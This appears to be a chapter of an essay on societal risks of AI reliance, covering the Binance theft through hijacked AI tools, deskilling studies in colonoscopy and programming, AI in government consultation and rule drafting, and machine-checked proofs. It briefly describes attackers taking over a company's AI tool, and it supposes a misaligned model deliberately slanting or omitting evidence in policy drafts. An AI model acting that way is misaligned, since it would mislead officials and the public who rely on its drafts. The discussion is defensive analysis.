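Three months later, a much more costly attack showed that hackers can use an organisation's own AI to attack it. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that they got inside by spending months holding fake job interviews, altering a developer tool and taking over some of Binance's AI tools. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the staff's habit of letting AI write their software.

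The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the attack, and that the hackers could have done everything else without AI. They may still have used AI for other parts of the attack. The FBI blames North Korea for the theft, and *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe the country's hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's argument, since criminals were running fake job interviews before they had AI to help.

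Segal's point matters for defenders because it concerns a risk they create themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read records and draw conclusions, so its staff could check the results before acting on them. But a tool that can act inside a company's systems may do harm before anybody reads its output, even if the model isn't misaligned. If the model follows a thief's instructions to steal money, the company is no better off than if the model had stolen it without being told to.

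Restricting what an AI tool can do on its own would help more than vetting the model or adding a second supplier, neither of which would have been enough to prevent this. For example, a large transfer could require approval from two people on a system the tool can't reach. That would give up some of the speed that makes the tool attractive.

Like Hugging Face, Binance recovered by rebuilding systems and cancelling the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Its recovery also required a great deal of money. Within five days, Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which very few companies could have done after losing $6 billion.

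## Doctors and programmers who lose or never gain skills

Hugging Face's engineers could check GLM-5.2's findings because they already knew how to read server logs. Curl's maintainers could reject a dangerous patch because they understood the code it would have changed. Both groups had learned these skills by doing the work themselves, and AI now does more of that work. If people lose such skills, they will be less able to do the work when AI is unavailable or to notice when it is wrong.

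*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again by the time the machine fails. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong and the normal methods may not work.

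Operators may not notice the failure. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. A control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that employers were relying on skills that the next generation would never have.

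Her argument implies that experts will lose their skills and that beginners will never develop them. Researchers have begun to test both predictions among people who use AI.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

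*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres switched it on or off at random by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In roughly the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648).

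A fall of six percentage points is too large to put down to chance, but AI isn't the only possible cause. The random dates allow a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI once the centres had it. But the fall is from the period before they had AI to the period after, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Budzyń and colleagues had no similar clinics without AI to compare with over the same months, whereas the researchers who studied Italy's ChatGPT ban could compare Italians with their neighbours.

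Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free time to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have missed more growths because they were busier or more tired. But those figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The mix of patients may also have changed. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the fall in detection, but the reason for the examination wasn't recorded in 37% of cases.

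Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the software helped and the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, the AI-assisted rate should probably have been higher. Something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection both with and without the software, or the doctors may have paid less attention even when it was on.

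Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using it. The same problem could distort the break-even rule for relying on AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men. It fell most at centres where it had started high. People with unusually good results in one period tend to be closer to average in the next whether or not they use AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the pattern.

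Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite gives this some support, because people's eyes moved less when AI was looking for growths. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks might search less carefully on a day without them, while still knowing what an adenoma looks like.

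In a published reply to letters about the study, its lead authors described it as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

### What happened when Norwegian doctors stopped using AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to record than adenomas because it doesn't require a laboratory.

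The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then down to 36.3% without it. Their last group of patients was older, and after adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from the starting level. These doctors had become dependent on AI in the sense that they did worse without it, but they had neither lost nor gained skill.

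Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. That fits a change in habit, but it would also fit if AI had never caused the Polish doctors' decline.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring about experts than it looks. AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The margin of error also allows for a lasting fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the researchers behind a Japanese study, likewise reports no sign that doctors got worse at working without AI. But that study lasted three years, and the doctors might have improved anyway in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

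### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence about beginners is stronger because researchers have run randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

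The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. On the quiz, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 65%. The measured gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, puts the second group's average at 67%. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

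The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers would need if an AI wrote faulty code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
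| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

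The twelve people in the last three groups averaged 69%, slightly better than the programmers without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. Asking AI to explain things may therefore preserve learning. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when fairly experienced people learn a new tool, not that AI stops beginners from becoming programmers. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which do more of the work and require users to think up fewer questions.

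### Pupils practising mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It assigned pupils to practise with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints and used input from teachers, or without AI. According to PsyPost, the pupils came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

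In practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the plain chatbot's users scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor's users scored about the same as them. The tutor avoided most of the harm, but its benefit in practice disappeared in the exam.

The pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton. Their teachers, seeing good practice scores, would probably have made the same mistake. An employer who looks only at work that staff produce with AI also can't easily tell what they can do without it.

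The gap between the two chatbots is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's study that the kind of help affects how much people learn, because the pupils didn't choose their chatbot, while the programmers chose how to use their assistant.

### When nobody is left who can do the work

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts whose skills decline from beginners who never develop them, and adds that companies are already hiring fewer beginners. Hiring fewer beginners can lead to a third kind of loss, in which an institution no longer employs anyone with the skill, even though no individual has forgotten it.

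Suppose a bank has twelve engineers who can repair its payment system without AI. Four retire every five years, and the bank replaces them with AI or with people who have never worked without it. After fifteen years, nobody at the bank can do the repair alone. The bank's output may have risen throughout, so its managers would not have seen the loss in their usual performance figures.

These losses would take different amounts of time to reverse. If the Polish doctors had only stopped searching carefully, they might recover after a few weeks without AI. A trainee who never learned the skill would need full training. Pedersen and colleagues cite research which found that doctors need to perform 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach adequate detection. At ten a week, even the lower number takes more than seven months. An institution with no experts left must first find someone to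 teach its trainees, which would be hard if every other institution had made the same savings.

### Skills that nobody misses

Most people can't navigate by the stars or do long division quickly, and they manage well. Losing a skill can free people to do something more useful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument for doctors in a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on examining the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. They think it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is missing, working badly or misleading them.

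Forgetting long division because of calculators is a good example of a harmless loss. Calculators are cheap, they work without a network, and no single company or government can switch them all off. They also give the right answer every time, so people rarely need to check. Someone who had to relearn long division could do it in a few weeks.

Autopilots are a less comforting example. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply, cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air when its autopilot fails, so pilots still have to be able to fly it. Bainbridge similarly distinguished processes that people can cheaply shut down from those they have to keep stable while they work out what is wrong.

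A colonoscopy clinic could handle a short software outage by postponing appointments. It would have more trouble if it suspected that the software was missing a particular kind of growth. Unless a doctor could spot those growths unaided, the mistake might be discovered only when a patient develops cancer. By contrast, Hugging Face's engineers could test whether an encryption key worked without knowing how to find one. People can safely give up a skill if they can check the AI's work without it and will still have the AI when they need it, but otherwise somebody has to keep the skill.

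### Practising without AI

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided," she wrote. She added that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in ordinary work.

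Van de Sande and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Separate measurement would cost little and would reveal a decline in unaided performance that could be missed in combined figures.

Switching AI off occasionally may not be enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, far more than most proposals would require, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that the doctors may not have found out what they had missed. Bainbridge argued that people build knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results. A clinic could try running recordings of unaided examinations through the software afterwards and showing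 doctors any growths they had overlooked.

The studies also provide little evidence about how quickly skills come back. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' examinations after they stopped using AI took place, on average, about four months later than their examinations with it. If they did badly for the first two weeks and then recovered, the overall figures would barely show it. But those two weeks would cover most of a shutdown as short as Fable 5's.

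People may also resist practising. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin stopped this only by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. If an employer only asks staff to work without AI on Fridays, they may practise much less than planned.

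Practice also reduces output. Suppose a team produces 300 units with AI and 100 without, but would produce only 60 without AI if it never practised. Working without AI one day in ten lowers its normal output to 280. If the only danger is an outage, practice raises average output only when the AI is unavailable more than a third of the time. But if practice also enables the team to notice when the AI is misleading it and switch the AI off, the team produces 100 units instead of doing 500 units of harm. Practice is then worthwhile if the AI is misleading just over 3% of the time, though a manager who considers only outages will probably cancel it.

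## Governments that use AI to read evidence and draft rules

Civil servants learn how a policy affects people partly by reading what those people write to the government, and they learn to write regulations through practice. AI can now do much of this reading and writing. If it does them well, a government could decide faster how to respond to a new danger. The British and American governments have both tried this, and their experience gives some idea of how much time it saves and how hard the results are to check.

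### Sorting the public's responses in Britain

The UK government asks the public for its views about 600 times a year, and some of these consultations draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample to list the common themes, then read every response and note which themes it mentions. A government team built a tool called Consult to do most of this. According to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), software first suggests themes for each question, and officials edit and approve the list. A language model then tags each response with the approved themes it mentions. Officials see how often each theme appears and can still read the original responses.

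The team tested the tagging on a consultation about reforming disability benefits, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept. A perfect match scores 1. If Consult tags a response with themes A and B, and the reviewer keeps both and adds C, the score is 0.8.

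Consult's agreement with a single reviewer averaged 0.816, while agreement between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult tags responses at least as well as people do. But the reviewers started from Consult's tags and changed the ones they disagreed with. Suppose Consult tags a response with themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but they score only 0.67 against each other, so Consult looks more reliable than the reviewers even if it missed both C and D.

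Consult did worse on responses that people sent through a campaign website. In the first round, two reviewers both started from its tags, yet it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with single reviewers, it scored 0.86. Officials may have improved the themes between rounds, but the team doesn't explain such a large jump. In a fairer test, people would tag some responses without seeing Consult's tags.

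Reviewers left Consult's tags unchanged for 73% of responses. In the rest, they added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so about three-quarters of the corrections filled in something missing. The team thinks this is because reviewers preferred to include more themes. It also found that the corrections hardly changed which themes were most common, but that comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Rare themes can be important because a consultation isn't a vote. One engineer who explains why a proposed rule would make brakes fail may matter more than thousands of people who dislike its cost.

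### How much time Consult saves

Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. The government thinks the tool could save 75,000 days of manual work a year, roughly the work of 340 full-time staff. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that analysing consultation responses now costs about £20 million a year and says early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper.

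Checking the tags takes much longer than producing them. In the benefits consultation, the median check took 19 seconds. Checking 50,000 responses at that pace would take about 260 hours, and probably longer because 22% of checks took at least a minute. Ten people could finish in a week or two. Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reports that Scottish officials reviewed all 2,000 responses by hand in Consult's first live trial. For large consultations, the government plans to stop reviewing every response individually.

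Consult speeds up only the reading of responses. People still need weeks to hear about a proposal and reply to it, lawyers have to check the resulting policy, and ministers have to agree on it. In 2025, the government announced that it would replace Ofwat, the water regulator. That means passing a law, setting up a new body and getting water companies to obey it, which will probably take years. Saving a few weeks of reading will hardly affect when the rivers get cleaner.

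### Drafting American transport rules with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 staff at the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini model drafting regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan early in 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. Complex rules can take months or years to write. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. He told colleagues that the rules needed to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

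The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing and leave the rest to staff. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the rule.

Several staff were alarmed. They said that rule writers need to know the subject, existing law and past court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes.

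Federal agencies have since reported more uses of AI in rule-making. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise public comments and detect their tone, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Treasury has a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents, as *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes.

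It is much harder to find out how well the drafting works. A Transportation employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published. Outsiders can't easily identify that rule or follow what happened to it. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling says that agencies don't acknowledge using AI for particular rules and that readers may not be able to detect it. Outsiders therefore can't compare rules drafted with and without AI for speed or for how well they survive in court.

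The department's 30-day target covers only the time it takes to get a draft ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. After that review, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The department must then answer the important comments, write a final version and often send it for another review. Opponents can sue, and inspectors have to enforce any rule that survives. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone" with rules. If the department sends out five times as many drafts and the number of reviewers stays the same, each draft may wait longer.

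A "good enough" draft could also waste time. American courts examine whether an agency reasoned properly in making a rule, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that inaccurate or inconsistent analysis falls short of that standard. If a court throws out a rule that took 30 days to draft, the agency may have to start again.

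### Accurate drafts that mislead

A draft can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a minister reads in a draft that new train brakes would cost £40 million a year and prevent two deaths. Both figures are right, but the draft omits that lower speed limits at ten junctions would prevent the same deaths for £3 million. A fact-checker would approve every sentence, and only someone who already knew about the junctions would notice the omission.

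A draft can also describe the same effect in different ways. If 40 people die each year, it can say that a measure saves two lives a year or that it fails to prevent 95% of the deaths. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models present facts when they have a goal to promote, draws on earlier research showing that equivalent descriptions can change people's decisions. It also cites work on *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

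Consult can mislead in a similar way through its list of themes. Reviewers said that 4.5% of responses raised something the list didn't cover, but that figure could leave out responses whose main point was lost in a broad theme. Suppose a disabled man writes that losing his benefit would force him to give up his job, because he spends the money on getting to work. If the list includes "financial hardship", a reviewer can tick that and treat his response as covered. The minister then learns that people are worried about money, but not that the reform might put some of them out of work.

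A misaligned model could deliberately omit or slant evidence in a draft, much as it might leave the most useful project off a list of defences. Officials who noticed the problem wouldn't know whether it was deliberate, because an honest model could produce the same draft by accident.

### Experiments on how AI changes writers' opinions

An AI's draft may sway an official who rewrites it and feels in control of the result. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to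 write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published in 2026, with 1,485 people in the first and 1,097 in the second. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and some received suggestions from a model told to favour the tests. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the opinions of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

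In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with AI again moved towards the view its suggestions favoured, while those of people without AI didn't. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight afterwards. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

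Why this happens is unclear. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a partial explanation: people who write with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging and expanding on the AI's. That would make omissions especially hard to notice, because a writer who is judging the model's points may never think of the missing one.

These experiments used deliberately biased models, but ordinary ones also change what people appear to think. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote three paragraphs about political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI versions, usually very lightly, and preferred the AI version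 to their own 63% of the time.

Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme. In follow-up studies, warning writers about this didn't reliably change how often they edited or chose the AI's text, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Röttger and colleagues reduced the distortion by training another model to select less distorting drafts, but people liked those drafts less.

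None of these studies tested officials writing regulations. An expert with firm views and a legal duty to explain a decision might be swayed less than someone writing a paragraph for an online study. But officials may use the same assistant every day, and the 2026 autocomplete experiments measured only the short-term effect. The results are a good reason not to rely on warnings or a quick human edit as the main safeguard.

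Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI tasks in general and wanted strict limits on what the systems could access. Those limits would help against a system that broke into a network, but they wouldn't keep officials from being misled by a memo it wrote.

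### Rival advisers who use the same model

Governments have always relied on biased advice. Companies want weaker rules, campaigners want stronger ones, and civil servants may want to protect their own departments. Dooling points out that even before AI, the public usually didn't know whether outside interests had supplied the wording of a regulation. Officials cope by listening to competing advisers, publishing their reasons and changing decisions that turn out badly. They could treat AI as one more biased adviser and never need to trust it completely.

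This reply is strong as long as the advisers have different biases. A minister can learn a lot from a car maker and a road safety charity even if neither is neutral. If both use the same model, they still have different interests and private knowledge, and they will ask it for different arguments. The car maker will still attack a costly rule and the charity will still defend it. Their disagreement still helps the minister judge the options that somebody has mentioned.

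AI is much less useful for finding options that nobody has mentioned. Suppose four advisers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a good alternative. If they work independently, the chance that all four overlook it is under 1%. If they all rely on one model that has a 30% chance of overlooking it, the chance could be close to 30%. A consultation might reveal the alternative, but this is less likely if respondents also ask the model what to say, or if the same model sorts their responses.

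Using several companies' models may not help enough. Röttger and colleagues tested three models and found no measure on which any two significantly distorted perceptions in opposite directions. This suggests that different companies' models can share a bias, but the study covered opinion paragraphs rather than policy advice, so it doesn't show that the models would overlook the same options. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes the UK ministry's own tool for analysing consultations. Running both British tools on the same responses would be a useful check if they don't depend on similar models.

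Officials can also list the options themselves before they ask a model. That would reveal some options the model left out, though it might not protect the officials' judgement. In the second autocomplete experiment, people had stated their opinions weeks earlier, and their views still shifted towards the model's.

### Reasons that are cheap to write

Outsiders can still check the facts, calculations and legal arguments in published reasons, whichever model wrote them. American agencies must also answer important objections. If a commenter describes the speed limits at the ten junctions, the agency should explain why it rejected those limits.

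But the agency has to notice the comment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. A comment like "I support the aim, but there is a cheaper way" doesn't fit neatly into those categories. If officials look only at the totals, they will miss the most useful part of the comment, which is the suggestion that a cheaper way exists.

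A long, careful reply to an objection also used to suggest that somebody had thought about it. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) repeats a warning that officials' engagement with comments could become superficial if AI reads them and drafts the answers. Skerry's organisation, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI to make regulations, but the warning doesn't depend on that position. A model can write plausible reasons for a decision that officials made for other reasons, or never properly considered.

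Telling the public which rules AI helped to write would make those rules easier to challenge in court, but it may do less for ordinary readers. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that a label didn't make AI-written policy arguments less convincing. Disclosure is also limited by what suppliers will share. According to Notice & Comment, standard American rules for buying commercial products are badly suited to making a supplier reveal its training data or audit logs. An agency could publish its instructions to the model and every draft, and still be unable to explain why the model left something out.

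### Reversing a bad decision

When everyone uses the same models, the right to reverse decisions holds up better than other safeguards. A later government can repeal a rule whoever drafted it, and it can learn that the rule is failing from accident counts, hospital records or complaints, which don't depend on the model's account of events. This works for a parking regulation, but less well for a safety rule whose first clear sign of failure is a train crash.

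Reversing a rule is also slow. An American agency usually has to propose the repeal, take comments and defend it in court, just as it did for the original rule. It also needs staff who understand the subject well enough to write a better one. If Gemini disappeared tomorrow, existing rules would stay in force. Experienced staff could go back to drafting without it, but an agency that had replaced them with proofreaders would find that harder.

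If officials discovered that a model had been slanting its drafts, they would need to review every rule it had influenced. An agency that hadn't recorded where it used AI wouldn't know which ones to review. Keeping such a record, with the drafts and the original public comments, takes little work, and the agency can't reliably reconstruct it later.

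## Proofs and programs that a simple checker can verify

AI help requires the least trust when success has an exact definition. For example, a program much simpler than the model can check every step of the model's proof of a theorem, so it makes no difference whether the model was honest, misaligned or guessing. It is hard to tell what an AI-written memo has left out, because nobody can define exactly what a complete memo contains.

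### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and the earlier steps. An AI can use any method to find a proof, and can fail thousands of times first, because the kernel examines only the finished proof.

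For example, suppose that addition has only two rules:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

Neither rule directly states that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. Someone could test this for a million numbers and still not know about the next one. But a proof needs only two parts:

- **Start:** 0 + 0 = 0, by the first rule.
- **Step:** Suppose that 0 + k = k. By the second rule, 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1, which equals k + 1. So if the claim is true for one number, it is true for the next.

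In a proof by induction, the kernel checks that the claim is true for 0 and that, if it is true for any number, it is also true for the next. These two short checks prove the claim for infinitely many numbers.

Suppose an AI claims that n + 1 = n for every n. The step works again, because if k + 1 = k, then adding 1 to both sides gives the same claim for the next number. A hurried reader might accept the proof, but the kernel would reject it because the start requires 0 + 1 = 0.

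### Accepting a proof before anyone understands it

The determinant and the permanent are two ways to turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2 and the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the two formulas differ only in their signs. A computer can find the determinant of a 20-row table in a few thousand steps, while the work for the permanent roughly doubles with each extra row, even with the best known method. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

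On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP by its model Claude, with a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own AI-written proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Three days later, 张 reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) that no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's whole proof by hand.

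The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepted the result within a day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he understands little of the proofs so far but considers the Lean check stricter than anything a journal would normally demand. He also raised his confidence in P ≠ NP, a more famous related conjecture, from 95% to 96%.

Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking it. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her as saying that the paper is so badly written that nobody can read it without AI help. Mathematicians may therefore need AI to understand a result, even when Lean can verify it without AI. If the models disappeared, people would find it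 harder to learn from the proof.

### Proving that a program is correct

A program can have a proof too. Someone writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. *My response to AI 2027* cites AI that can do this as one reason for Buterin's optimism about secure code.

A well-known early example is seL4, an operating system core that controls what other programs on a machine can do. In 2009, its developers proved that roughly 10,000 lines of C code met their specification. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), later proofs covered the machine code and showed that information couldn't leak between programs meant to be separate.

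Verified software has remained rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). Earlier automated systems proved only about 12–48% of the theorems they attempted. AI has since improved quickly, though unevenly. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a system on theorems from seL4. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports scores on DafnyBench, which tests whether models can restore missing proof hints in Dafny programs. *SeVerus* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild deleted parts of proofs for Rust programs.

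| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| seL4 theorems, earlier system | 27% of 340 |
| seL4 theorems, February 2026 | 52% of 660 |
| DafnyBench, original study | about 68% |
| DafnyBench, later test with newer models | about 89% |
| TLA-RS (Rust), November 2026 | about 160 of 180 |
| NRKernel (Rust), November 2026 | 47 of 153 |

The two seL4 results come from different samples, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress exactly. On Anvil, a Rust project with 655 lemmas (intermediate results), the agents succeeded only when they received almost the entire proof. Success rates also depend on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on writing programs and proving them correct. On one set of 157 tasks, the best model succeeded on 76% in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a tool for Rust.

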